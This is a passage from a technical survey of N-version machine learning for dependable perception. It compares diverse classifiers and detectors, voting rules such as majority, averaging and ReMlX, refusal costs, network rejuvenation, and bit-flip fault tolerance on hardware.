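Object detectors are a harder case because they can miss objects, report objects that are not there or put them in the wrong place. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* compared seven detectors in a driving simulator, including the transformer-based RT-DETR. The study calculates error coverage per object instead of per image, and treats a false report by one detector like a missed object, as an error that the other detectors can cover.

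Pairs of similar detectors had the lowest coverage, between 0.845 and 0.855 for pairs drawn from three versions of YOLO. The highest coverage for any pair was 0.929, for FCOS and SSD. Both are convolutional, so a large difference between detectors did not require a transformer. The best group of three added a transformer, RT-DETR, to FCOS and SSD and reached 0.947.

High coverage did not guarantee good results, however. The study also measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false reports. FCOS alone scored 0.570. Paired with SSD, it scored 0.551 when the system kept every object that either detector reported, and 0.445 when it kept only objects that both reported. SSD was the weakest of the five detectors whose individual scores the study gives. Pairing FCOS with the strongest, RetinaNet, gave a lower coverage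 of 0.913 but better scores of 0.588 and 0.569 under the same two rules.

Adding SSD to a larger group also lowered the score. Together, YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet and FCOS scored 0.588 when the system kept every reported object. Adding SSD as a fifth member raised coverage from 0.950 to 0.956 but lowered the score to 0.563, because its additional false reports outweighed the few objects that only it found.

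### Independent training and deliberate differences

In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that independently trained networks are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. They varied three "independence factors": the training process, the network and the data. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining the resulting versions improved fault tolerance, and independent training data reduced shared failures the most.

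This agrees with Sharkey and Sharkey's results, but Partridge ranked the type of network above the data. Such rankings depend on how much the developer varies each factor.

Calling these factors sources of independence can be misleading. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* warns against confusing independent development with design diversity. Two teams that never communicate can still choose the same method and have trouble with the same inputs, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Design diversity requires the teams to make different choices. The study contrasts this with the Boeing 777 flight computers, whose designers gave up some independence by letting several teams collaborate because they expected this to catch more mistakes in the specification.

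The study draws on Littlewood and Miller's theory to give three conditions under which different choices should reduce common failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, failures common under one choice must have different causes from those common under the other, and neither method can be better than the other. The second condition is difficult to check because a developer can choose different architectures but can't directly choose what evidence a network uses to recognise a sign. The third rules out many of the combinations described above, because one network was clearly the best.

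The researchers trained 14 networks and tested all 364 possible groups of three on ImageNet to see what different architectures achieve in practice. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers and architectures found by automated search. With majority voting and ties settled at random, the great majority of groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the networks' outputs worked better, but many groups still gained nothing.

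The groups that disagreed most tended to gain least, which may only mean that their members were less accurate. The study also measured diversity by comparing how much each pixel contributes to each network's decision. This measure would count two networks as different if one recognised a taxi from its colour and the other from the sign on its roof, even though their answers agree. It predicted the gain from averaging better than disagreement did. On damaged pictures, however, the average accuracy of the members was a better predictor than either measure of diversity.

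A second test shows that networks with different architectures can still be too alike for combining them to help. The researchers trained one large network and extracted 11 smaller ones from it, which differed in width and depth but shared some of their weights. Of the 165 possible groups of three, none improved on its best member by more than 0.04 percent. The study attributes the small gain to the smaller networks having been trained together as parts of the large one.

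Separately trained architectures gave more varied answers. The study compared a mixed group, made up of a transformer, a ResNet-50 and a network from a search program, with a group of three ResNet-50 networks trained to disagree. It used an index of how evenly the answers spread over the categories, with 0 meaning that all three answers were the same. On pictures with lines that the group classified wrongly, the index was 0.77 for the mixed group and 0.69 for the ResNet-50 group. On pictures classified correctly, it was 0.37 for the mixed group and 0.31 for the ResNet-50 group. The mixed group would therefore give more warnings about wrong answers, but also some more false alarms.

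### One network with altered pictures

A developer with only one good network can still get several answers from it by altering the picture, because a small change can move a picture across the boundary between two categories. Researchers usually study such changes as a weakness because they can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but Machida points out that they can also correct a wrong one. A system with a trained network needs only an extra processing step, which a developer can add even after the system is in use.

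Machida gave the same CNN four versions of each test digit: the original, one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated by 20 degrees and one with random noise. The CNN had trained only on ordinary digits. It misread 109 of the originals, 393 of the shifted copies, 691 of the rotated copies and 128 of the noisy ones. Even so, coverage rose from 0.9891 to 0.9957, because the CNN correctly read at least one altered copy of 66 of the 109 digits it had misread in the original.

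Of the 109 digits the CNN had misread, it misread 93 again when it received the noisy copy, but only 70 when it received the shifted one. The noise changed few answers, right or wrong, whereas the shift corrected more failures but also introduced many new ones.

As a result, the CNN read all four copies correctly for only 90.27 percent of the digits. On the traffic signs, coverage rose from 0.9484 to 0.9655, but the CNN read all four copies correctly for only 65.83 percent of the signs. On the stop signs, coverage did not improve, because the CNN misread every altered copy of the three signs that it had misread in the original. It read all four copies correctly for only 13 of the stop signs (28.89 percent), mainly because rotation made it misread 31. Machida advises against altered inputs in such a case.

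Several cameras can provide different pictures without altering them artificially. A system can also send alternate frames from one camera to two copies of a network. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* placed five cameras side by side on a simulated car, 30 centimetres apart, and ran the same detector on each view. Coverage rose from 0.806 with the central camera alone to 0.903 with all five. Running five different detectors on the central camera's picture gave a coverage of 0.956.

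Adding the other cameras nevertheless made the combined output worse. When the system kept every reported object, the precision score fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five. The study scored every view against the objects visible to the central camera, but an object may be hidden from another camera or appear in a different place. On their own, the two outermost views scored only 0.206 and 0.243. A detector reports positions, so a system that uses several views has to convert those positions before comparing them.

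SoftFusion, a program described in *Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems* (Latifi, 2023), makes such a conversion for artificial alterations. It creates several altered copies of a picture, runs one detector on all of them, and reverses the effect of each alteration on the reported positions before merging them. This improved average precision by 3.45 percent. Detection slowed by less than 25 percent because the program processes the copies as a batch.

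### PolygraphMR

Altering the input causes fewer new failures if each altered copy is classified by a network trained on images altered in the same way. PolygraphMR (Latifi et al., 2020) uses this approach to detect wrong answers. A network's own confidence score does not reliably indicate whether its answer is right. In six well-known ImageNet networks, nearly 10 percent of all answers were wrong despite a score of at least 60 percent.

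Latifi first tried networks that differed only in their starting weights, using a small convolutional network that classified 74.7 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a majority vote, the share of wrong outputs fell from 25.2 percent to about 20 percent, and adding more networks did not lower it further. Requiring all 30 networks to agree cut wrong outputs to 1 percent, but it also cut correct outputs to 40.4 percent. Because a stricter voter rejects many right answers along with the wrong ones, PolygraphMR adds diversity so that the voter does not have to be so strict.

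The system works in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the picture. One is the original, and each of the others goes through a simple alteration, such as a mirror reflection or a change in brightness or contrast.
2. Each copy goes to its own network. The networks have the same architecture, but each has trained on pictures with its own alteration.
3. A network's vote counts only if its score for that category reaches a set threshold.
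4. The system outputs the category with the most votes, and marks the answer as unreliable if too few networks voted for it.

A program starts with the original network and adds altered versions one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most wrong answers, until the group is large enough. The developer then tries different thresholds on a validation set and picks a combination that gives the desired balance between right answers and undetected wrong ones.

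Latifi tested PolygraphMR on six combinations of network and data set, from MNIST to ImageNet, and compared systems that gave as many accepted right answers as the original network alone. PolygraphMR rejected some of the original network's right answers but made up for them by correcting some of its wrong ones. On average, four networks with different starting weights removed 29 percent of the original network's wrong outputs, while four PolygraphMR networks removed 40.8 percent and six removed 48.2 percent.

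PolygraphMR's advantage came mostly from the altered pictures rather than from its decision rule. On CIFAR-10, applying that rule to six ordinary copies helped only a little, and even 100 ordinary copies with the rule removed fewer wrong answers than six PolygraphMR networks. Mirroring the pictures helped on ImageNet even though the original networks had already trained on randomly mirrored pictures. A network that always receives mirrored pictures can apparently learn to classify them differently from one that receives a mixture.

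Running four networks one after another takes about four times as much time and energy. Latifi reduced both, first by computing with less precise numbers. AlexNet alone began to lose accuracy below 17 bits per number, but the four networks together could use 14 bits because the vote made up for some of the individual losses. Latifi also ran two networks first and started the others only if those two did not settle the answer. Two were enough for most pictures. With both changes, the system used less than twice the original network's time and energy on average and still detected 33.5 percent of wrong answers. Difficult pictures still needed all four networks, so running them in stages did not shorten the longest response time on a single processor.

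The thesis compares this approach with using a better network. Replacing ResNet20 with the larger DenseNet40 on CIFAR-10 reduced wrong answers by 18 percent and took more than six times the computation. Four ResNet20 networks in PolygraphMR reduced them by 49 percent with four times the computation. DenseNet40 replaced wrong answers with right ones, raising accuracy from 91.5 to 93.1 percent. PolygraphMR still gave 91.5 percent right answers, and reduced wrong ones by leaving about 4 percent of pictures without a reliable answer. Those refusals may be acceptable in a car that can slow down safely, but the better network may be worth the extra computation in a system that must always act.

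### Coverage and the choice of an answer

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* points out that error coverage sets an upper limit on any voter's accuracy, and that the share of inputs all versions get right sets a lower limit, provided the voter never rejects a unanimous answer. The gap between the limits is the most that the choice of voter can change accuracy. For Machida's three networks on the digits, the limits are 0.9971 and 0.9766, and a majority vote reaches 0.9910.

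Coverage does not identify which version is right on a given digit. Exactly two of the three networks were right on 144 digits, and only one was right on another 61. If the two wrong networks give the same answer, the voter receives two matching answers and one different answer, just as it does when two networks are right. The categories alone therefore don't show whether the majority is correct. Always following the majority gives the right answer on about 70 percent of these 205 digits.

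Detecting a failure is easier, so Machida recommends using several versions mainly for detection. The table shows what would happen on the 10,000 digits if the system answered only when all versions agreed. When every version misreads a digit, their wrong answers may still differ, so there could be fewer wrong outputs and more refusals than the table shows.

| Versions | Wrong outputs, at most | No answer, at least |
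|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 109 | 0 |
| CNN with original and noisy copy | 93 | 51 |
| CNN with original and shifted copy | 70 | 362 |
| CNN with all four copies | 43 | 930 |
| CNN and expanded network | 46 | 106 |
| CNN, dense and expanded networks | 29 | 205 |
| CNN, random forest and SVM | 66 | 373 |

By this standard, the three networks are clearly useful, although their majority vote was no better than the best of them. They would give at most 29 wrong outputs, compared with 89 for the expanded network alone, and would refuse about 2 percent of the digits. High coverage can also require many refusals. The CNN with four copies of each digit and the pair of different networks allow almost the same number of wrong outputs, but the CNN refuses nearly nine times as many digits. A milder rotation, or networks trained on the altered digits as in PolygraphMR, would probably reduce its refusals.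 With the alterations Machida tested, training a second network would be the better choice if the developer can do so.

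## Combining the outputs and replacing faulty networks

A voter turns the versions' answers into one output or a refusal. Its rule determines which failures the system masks, so that the output is still right, and which it only detects, leaving the system with no answer to act on. The table compares five rules.

| Rule | Masks | Only detects | Gives a wrong output when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | one failure | three different answers | two versions give the same wrong answer |
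| Unanimity of three | nothing | any failure that the three don't share | all three give the same wrong answer |
| Two versions that must agree | nothing | one version's failure, or two different wrong answers | both give the same wrong answer |
| Average of scores | a failure that the other scores outweigh | nothing, unless the voter also requires a minimum score | a wrong category has the highest average |
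| Weighted vote | failures of versions that hold less than half the weight | a split in which no answer gets half the weight | a wrong answer gets at least half the weight |

### Majority and unanimity

Majority and unanimity are two settings of k-out-of-n voting, in which at least k of the n versions must give the same answer. If k is more than half of n, the rule masks up to n − k failures, and the output is wrong only if at least k versions share the same wrong answer. With five versions, requiring three matching answers masks two failures, requiring four masks one, and requiring all five masks none. Raising k lets fewer shared mistakes through but masks fewer failures.

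Requiring all versions to agree is a poor defence against broken hardware. If one of three versions breaks and outputs nonsense from then on, the system rejects almost every picture, even though the other two versions still work. Unanimity is more useful against ordinary misreadings, which affect only some pictures. In Machida's digit test with three neural networks, it would let through fewer wrong answers than a majority vote but reject about 2 percent of the digits.

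A plurality vote accepts the most common answer even if fewer than half of the versions give it, so three matching right answers out of seven can beat four different wrong ones. In 2021 experiments with seven networks and faulty training data, Chan and colleagues found plurality and majority voting equally good. They also measured how widely the seven answers spread, using an index that is 0 when all agree and 0.52 when all differ, given 43 possible traffic signs. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, the index averaged 0.07 when the majority was right and 0.35 when it was not. A voter can therefore treat a wide spread as a warning, at least when the wrong labels are random, as they were in these experiments.

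### Averages and enormous scores

A majority vote uses only each network's top category. Averaging the scores also uses each network's confidence, which helped slightly in the German traffic sign test with three convolutional networks. But averaging can give a broken network far more influence than a single vote would.

Suppose that networks A and B are healthy, and a flipped bit has turned one of C's weights into a huge number. The camera shows a 30 sign, and the networks return these raw scores:

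| Network | "Speed limit 30" | "Speed limit 80" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C (corrupted) | 1 | 4,000 |
| Average | 4 | 1,335 |

Averaging selects 80, while a majority vote selects 30 by two to one. In the average, C would outweigh even a hundred healthy networks like A. If the fault produces an undefined value instead of a large one, the average is undefined too.

A common remedy is the softmax function, which converts a network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. C can then give "80" a score of at most 1. If A gives "30" a score of 0.9 and B gives it 0.8, with the rest going to "80", the averages are 0.57 and 0.43 and the system reads the sign correctly. If A and B each give "30" only 0.6, the averages are 0.40 and 0.60, and the fault in C makes the system misread the sign. Averaging is safe against any fault in C only if the leads of A and B over the wrong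 category add up to more than 1. A majority vote is safe as long as A and B both score the right category highest. Taking the median of the raw scores would also work here, since the medians are 5 for "30" and 3 for "80".

With five networks, the leads of the four healthy ones must add up to more than 1, which is easy on a simple task. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, tested such groups on the MNIST digits, averaging scores after softmax. They replaced one network in each group with one trained without three of the ten digits. Accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percent, although the average lead of the top category shrank by up to about 12 percent. The fault was mild because the replacement still recognised seven digits and its scores stayed between 0 and 1.

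Kovács and colleagues also used a program called Marabou to look for inputs on which one faulty network changes the group's answer, or to prove that there are none. Marabou cannot represent softmax, so here they added up raw scores instead. The proofs therefore apply to a different rule from the one in the accuracy tests, and under this rule a single enormous score can decide the group's answer.

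### Weighted votes and ReMlX

A designer can give more accurate versions more weight, but with three versions, fixed weights change very little. When two versions agree, they outvote the third unless it has more weight than both together, and in that case the system depends on that one version for every picture. Otherwise, fixed weights matter only when all three answers differ. In larger groups, weights can also let a minority win, such as when two strong versions outweigh three weak ones.

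The weight given to each network has to change from picture to picture if one network is to overrule a wrong pair without being permanently in charge. *ReMlX* (2025), by Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, calculates the weights from the parts of the picture that each network relies on. Two networks relying on the same features should count for less than two that reach an answer separately. In one example, two of three networks trained on partly wrong labels mistook a "no vehicles" sign for a speed limit of 100. They relied on the blank interior of the sign, while the third network relied on its thick outline and read it correctly. The two wrong networks were more accurate overall, at 85 and 82 percent compared with 72 for the third, so weights based on accuracy would not have helped.

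ReMlX works in the following steps:

1. If all the networks agree, it outputs their answer.
2. Otherwise it makes a heat map for each network, showing how strongly each pixel affects that network's answer. It averages the map over several copies of the picture with random noise added.
3. It compares the maps in pairs and gives each network a diversity value δ, which is high if its map is unlike the others.
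4. It calculates the map's sparseness σ, the share of values close to zero.
5. It gives the network the weight c·δ·tanh(20σ), where c is the network's confidence in its answer. The last factor is already 0.96 at σ = 0.1, so it mainly penalises networks whose maps cover almost the whole picture.
6. It outputs the answer that has at least half of the total weight. If there is none, Chan and colleagues count the result as a misprediction.

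Chan and colleagues say δ is the reciprocal of the cosine distance between maps, but their reasoning fits the reciprocal of cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. Suppose the maps of the wrong pair have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the third map. The average similarities are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.2, and their reciprocals are 1.8, 1.8 and 5. If the other factors are equal, the third network gets 58 percent of the weight and outvotes the pair. With the reciprocal of distance, the pair would easily outvote the third network. Using the average distance itself would not work either, because with three networks the pair's values always add up to at least as much as the third network's.

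Chan and colleagues first checked how much a better voter could help. They trained three networks on the German traffic signs, once with clean labels and once with 30 percent of the labels wrong, and counted how many networks classified each test picture correctly. The published percentages for these counts don't quite add up to 100.

| Networks that are right | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
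| Three | 79% | 58% |
| Two | 15% | 24% |
| One | 3% | 12% |
| None | 1% | 4% |

A majority vote is correct for the pictures in the top two rows, whose combined share falls from about 94 to 82 percent. A weighted vote could correct some of the pictures in the third row, which grows from 3 to 12 percent, but it could also make errors on some of the 24 percent in the second row, which the majority gets right.

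On average, ReMlX was 12 percent more resilient than stacking, in which another trained classifier makes the final decision from the networks' scores, and 24 percent more resilient than a majority vote or an average. Its advantage was largest when the faults were wrong labels or missing examples. With repeated examples, it was about level with stacking. ReMlX was 15 percent slower than stacking and had 4.5 times the overhead of a majority vote. On traffic signs it added 0.07 seconds on average and 0.32 seconds at worst, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about nine metres.

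The 2021 study by Chan and colleagues concluded instead that a simple majority is enough in most cases and other rules would add little. Differences between the two studies explain the disagreement. The 2021 study used seven networks and random wrong labels, so the networks' mistakes were scattered. With 30 percent of labels wrong, better weights could have gained at most 8 points on the traffic signs. The 2025 study used three networks, and its wrong labels followed confusions common in real data, which makes two networks more likely to share a mistake. This is closer to real labelling errors, so a designer with only three versions should not rely on the 2021 result.

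ReMlX may be a poor choice against hardware faults. A network with corrupted parameters may well rely on unusual parts of the image, and ReMlX gives more weight to a network's output when its heat map differs from the others'. Chan and colleagues tested ReMlX only with faulty training data.

### What a refusal costs

Refusing to answer is safe only if the rest of the system can cope without one. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of transport. A car that cannot read a sign can try again on the next image or brake, if it still has enough distance. Railway control systems exchange messages in a regular cycle and treat a component as broken if it stays silent for many cycles, and they can then bring the train to a safe stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers need another way to keep it operating.

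Khokhar and colleagues recommend counting refused right answers separately from refused wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 signs, and a checking component refuses 150 answers, 80 of them wrong. Wrong outputs fall from 100 to 20, a reduction of 80 percent, but right outputs also fall, from 900 to 830. Refusing every answer would reduce wrong outputs by 100 percent, so the reduction alone is not enough to judge the system.

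Khokhar and colleagues' tests with DenseNet121, a convolutional network, show that refusals can remove more right answers than wrong ones. The figures are averages over collections of flowers, faces and food, and the tests included pictures that the researchers had altered. With a check on the input that rarely rejected anything, the network gave 78.7 percent right answers, 18.1 percent wrong ones and 3.2 percent refusals. When it had to refuse every answer with a score below 0.8, it gave 62.2 percent right answers, 5.1 percent wrong ones and 32.7 percent refusals. The stricter rule therefore avoided 13 wrong answers per 100 pictures but lost more than 16 right ones. Of all the designs the researchers tested, a vote among classifiers that could each refuse left the fewest wrong outputs, but it also refused many right answers.

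A system that cannot stop could use recovery blocks instead. It runs one version at a time, moving to the next whenever an answer fails a check. Khokhar and colleagues advise starting with versions that rarely give a wrong answer, even if they often refuse to answer, and ending with one that seldom refuses. In their image tests, a chain that ended this way seldom refused but gave many wrong answers, much like DenseNet121 alone. A fallback version therefore keeps the system running, but it has to handle the images on which the other versions were too uncertain to answer.

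### Voting on detected objects

When the networks detect objects, the voter first has to work out which reports refer to the same object. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), count two reports as a match if they have the same label and the area their boxes share is more than 80% of the total area the two boxes cover.

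This is a strict condition. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels overlap by 0.82 if one is shifted 10 pixels to the side, but by only 0.79 if it is shifted 12. For a distant car 20 pixels wide, a difference of 3 pixels is enough to prevent a match, so the voter can fail to count two detections of the same car as agreement. A lower threshold would allow more matches but could merge two cars that are close together. Matches also don't always form clear groups. If three boxes are each 100 pixels wide, with B 10 pixels to the right of A and C 10 pixels to the right of B, then B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other.

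Under a majority rule, a detector's failure to report an object counts as a vote against it, so the system ignores a pedestrian whom only one of three detectors finds. Keeping every reported object would include that pedestrian, but a single corrupted detector could then add many obstacles that don't exist. In the 2024 study, a corrupted detector produced many false boxes in front of the car.

Wen and colleagues tested majority voting in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three sizes of the detector YOLOv5. They corrupted detectors by changing weights in a randomly chosen layer, using random values between −100 and 300. When the detectors did not agree, the car kept its speed and steering unchanged.

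| Detectors in the car | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One corrupted | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one corrupted | 13 of 20 |
| Two corrupted | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one corrupted | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two corrupted | 12 of 20 |
| Three corrupted | 8 of 10 |

A healthy detector working alone never caused a collision, but the car crashed in 13 of 20 runs when that detector's output had to match a corrupted detector's. The pair detected the fault but could not replace the wrong output, while three detectors masked the fault. Retrying on the next frame did not help because the corrupted weights affected every frame, so the disagreement persisted.

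The result depends on the car keeping its speed after a refusal. This was dangerous because the car started each run moving and close behind another vehicle, and braking might have prevented some of the collisions. All the runs used one short route, on which the healthy detectors made no serious mistakes, so the test measures how well voting copes with corrupted weights but not with objects that every detector misses.

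### Reloading networks from safe storage

Voting can mask a corrupted network but does not repair it. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines voting with rejuvenation, which periodically restarts each network and reloads it from safe storage. The system reloads one network at a time while the others keep working. It also reloads networks that seem healthy, because a corrupted network may still respond on time.

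Reloading a network from a stored copy repairs flipped bits in the weights. It does not correct the effects of wrong training labels, which are also in the copy, or permanent defects such as a memory cell stuck at 1. An attacker can repeat a successful attack after a reload, so Wen and colleagues suggest changing something each time, such as the arrangement of the program in memory.

The benefit was calculated with a mathematical model in which a network is healthy, corrupted but still answering, or dead. A fault corrupts a network after 1,523 seconds on average, and the corrupted network stops answering after another 1,523 seconds. The system then detects this and reloads the network in about half a second. In the model with rejuvenation, the system also reloads one randomly chosen network every 300 seconds. The failure rates come from AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, which misread an average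 of 6.3 percent of pictures of German traffic signs when healthy and 24.0 percent after fault injection.

| Versions | Reliability without rejuvenation | Reliability with rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

In this model, a single network without rejuvenation is healthy half the time, with a reliability of 0.937, and corrupted half the time, with a reliability of 0.760, which gives an average of 0.848. Rejuvenation, which regularly reloads the network, keeps it healthy for longer and raises the average to 0.920. That is higher than three versions achieve without rejuvenation.

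Two versions score higher than three because of how the model counts refusals. When two versions disagree, the voter gives no answer, which the model does not count as a failure. With three versions, the model counts a failure whenever two are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. The next table gives the expected outcomes for healthy networks, calculated from their average failure rate (p = 0.063) and the share of failures two networks have in common, which Wen and colleagues measured as α = 0.444.

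| Healthy versions | Right | Wrong, at most | No answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Two | 90.2% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Three | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0% |

Two versions give the fewest wrong answers but also the fewest right ones. They are the better choice for a car that can slow down safely whenever they disagree, but the worst choice for a system that needs an answer every time. AlexNet alone was right 96.0 percent of the time, a higher rate than any in the table.

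The paper itself gives three healthy versions a reliability of 0.9886, which is doubtful. It prints the failure probability of the vote in two forms that disagree. One is

3αp(1 − α) + α²p,

which gives a reliability of 0.941. It follows from the same counting as in the digit experiment, with three shared-failure rates of αp minus twice the rate α²p at which all three fail. The other form is

[3αp(1 − α) + α²]p,

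which gives 0.985. Neither matches 0.9886, although the second would if α were about 0.370.

The problem affects the comparison between one and three versions. The paper lists reliabilities of 0.989, 0.882, 0.816 and 0.927 for systems with no, one, two and three corrupted networks, which would make three corrupted networks more reliable than two healthy ones and a corrupted one. The published 0.903 for three versions is almost exactly the average of these four numbers. Recalculating them with α = 0.444 and the first form of the formula gives an average of about 0.84, slightly below the 0.848 for a single version. The benefit of rejuvenation is better supported, because the single-version figures don't use the disputed formula.

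Wen and colleagues also tested rejuvenation in CARLA, with three YOLOv5 detectors on eight routes. The car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without rejuvenation and in none of 40 runs with rejuvenation every 3 seconds. The paper's average collision rate of 33.5 percent without rejuvenation is the share of simulation frames in which the car was in a collision, not the share of runs.

The runs lasted only about 30 seconds, so Wen and colleagues accelerated the faults. A fault corrupted a detector after 8 seconds on average, about 190 times sooner than in the mathematical model. The test therefore shows that reloading can keep up with very frequent faults, but it does not give a collision rate for real driving. It also favoured rejuvenation, because the system prioritised corrupted detectors with a probability of two thirds, and a real system may not know which detectors are corrupted.

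The car crashed less often when the interval between reloads was shorter. On one route, it crashed in none of five runs with an interval of 3 seconds, in one with 5 seconds, in two with 7 and in three with 9, compared with four of five without rejuvenation. An interval longer than the average time between faults brought little benefit, although five runs per setting are too few for a precise comparison.

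### Faults in the voter

Both driving studies assume that the voter never fails, and the 2025 study assumes the same of the reloading mechanism. But a faulty voter can turn three right answers into a wrong output. Suppose three versions each fail independently on 1 percent of pictures, so that their majority is wrong on one picture in 3,400. If the voter fails on one picture in 1,000, the system fails on about one in 770. The voter matters less when the versions share many failures. In the earlier example with snow-covered signs, the same voter would raise the failure rate only from 0.51 to 0.61 percent.

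A simple voter is easier to make reliable. A majority vote needs only a few comparisons, so engineers can test the voter thoroughly or build three copies, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did. If the voter shares a chip with the networks, as a combiner on an FPGA (a chip with reprogrammable circuits) may do, it is exposed to the same radiation. Stacking replaces the voter with another trained classifier, whose weights can be corrupted by a bit flip and whose training data may contain wrong labels. ReMlX spends 85 percent of its running time on heat maps, comparisons and weights, and only 15 percent on the networks' predictions, so its voting stage is heavily exposed to hardware faults and programming mistakes.

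The reloading mechanism needs protection too. If the stored copy of a network is damaged, every reload will restore the same fault, and a bug in the reloading program could corrupt all the networks one after another. A checksum, a number calculated from the stored weights, can reveal a damaged copy before the system loads it, but it cannot detect weights that were already wrong when the developer saved them.

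## Diverse networks in place of triplicated ones against bit flips

A flipped bit can ruin a network or change nothing noticeable, depending on which bit it is. Developers often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent e, which sets the scale, and 23 give the fraction f, which sets the digits. The value is

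±(1 + f) · 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷.

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 126. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, making it 254, and turns the weight into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00000000000000000003 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

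In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) do the same arithmetic for a 16-bit format with an equally long exponent. A single flip in the fraction changes a weight by at most half its size, and a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent only shrinks it. The dangerous flips are those from 0 to 1 in the exponent, and the top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in size, as most are.

Most flips are harmless, but the harmful ones are not rare. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), Pranto, Kim and colleagues flipped every bit of a small digit-reading network, one at a time. In 48 percent of the network's 21,840 weights, at least one flip reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth. Each weight has 32 bits, so at least 1.5 percent of all the bits could do this much damage.

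Whole-number formats limit the damage from a bit flip. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale shared across the layer. If the scale is 1/128, the computer stores 0.5 as 64, and no single flip can change the weight by more than 1. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports an experiment that disturbed real hardware with electromagnetic pulses. One pulse widened the range of the 32-bit weights about 10³⁹-fold and turned more than 1 percent of them into undefined values, while 8-bit and 4-bit weights stayed within the limits of their scale.

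### Weights, intermediate values and circuits

A bit flip in a stored weight affects every picture until the system reloads the weight, while a flip in an intermediate value, such as a unit's output, usually affects only the current picture. Intermediate values can still be a weak point, because the processor may add up a unit's weighted sum in 32 bits even when the weights have only 8. The top bits of such a sum are normally unused, and a flip in one of them creates a very large number. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, injected flips into each kind of value separately and found the 32-bit values more sensitive than the 8-bit ones.

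Large language models compute far more intermediate values than they have weights. In a test by Ko and colleagues, a model with about a billion weights computed 156 billion intermediate values per run. The researchers flipped only top exponent bits, an average of 0.15 per run, and one run in 100 still performed at nearly the level of random guessing.

An FPGA, or reprogrammable chip, has a third kind of memory to protect, the configuration memory, which determines what each circuit does and how the circuits connect. A bit flip there can make a multiplier give wrong results for every weight that passes through it, or stop the chip. The system has to rewrite the configuration to fix the error, because reloading the weights leaves the flipped bit in place.

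### The cost of identical copies

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) masks any of these flips if only one copy is affected. But on a fixed budget of chip area, memory or time, each copy can use only about a third of the total, and smaller networks are usually less accurate. Voting among identical copies does not recover the lost accuracy. If several different small networks together match one large network, however, they provide redundancy with little or no loss of accuracy.

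However, the networks must not differ too much. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Tolerant Convolutional Neural Networks on FPGAs With Ensemble Learning*, point out that if each member is good at different images, losing one means losing the correct answers it contributed. For reliability, they want members whose abilities overlap enough that the rest can still classify images accurately when one fails.

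Identical copies also make faults easier to detect. Healthy copies given the same input produce exactly the same output, so any difference reveals a fault. Diverse networks disagree on some hard images even when healthy, so a single disagreement doesn't show a fault.

### Small ResNets on one chip

Gao and colleagues tested the idea with ResNets of different depths. A 110-layer ResNet classified 92.67 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They replaced it with groups of three or four ResNets chosen from versions with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. All the groups reached about 94 percent, although the three smallest networks have only 96 layers in total.

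The table compares the hardware needs of a group of three networks with those of a single ResNet-110. The systems take about the same time per image.

| | One ResNet-110 | Three different ResNets | ResNet-110 with TMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and registers | 1 | 1.7 | about 3 |
| Multipliers | 1 | 0.75 | about 3 |
| On-chip memory | 1 | 1.19 | about 3 |
| Accuracy without faults | 92.67% | about 94% | 92.67% |

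TMR with ResNet-110 needed more multipliers than the chip had, so Gao and colleagues built one copy and gave the voter fault-free outputs in place of the other two. Three copies of ResNet-20 did fit and used slightly fewer resources than the mixed group, but they were only 90.7 percent accurate. Three copies of ResNet-56 would have been a stronger comparison, because all the small networks run on the same type of circuit. But accuracy rose with depth, so even these would have scored below 92.67 percent.

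The component that merges the outputs, the combiner, also looks for a faulty member:

1. It adds up the members' scores for each category and outputs the category with the highest total.
2. It times each network. If an output arrives too early or too late, the combiner leaves out that network's scores.
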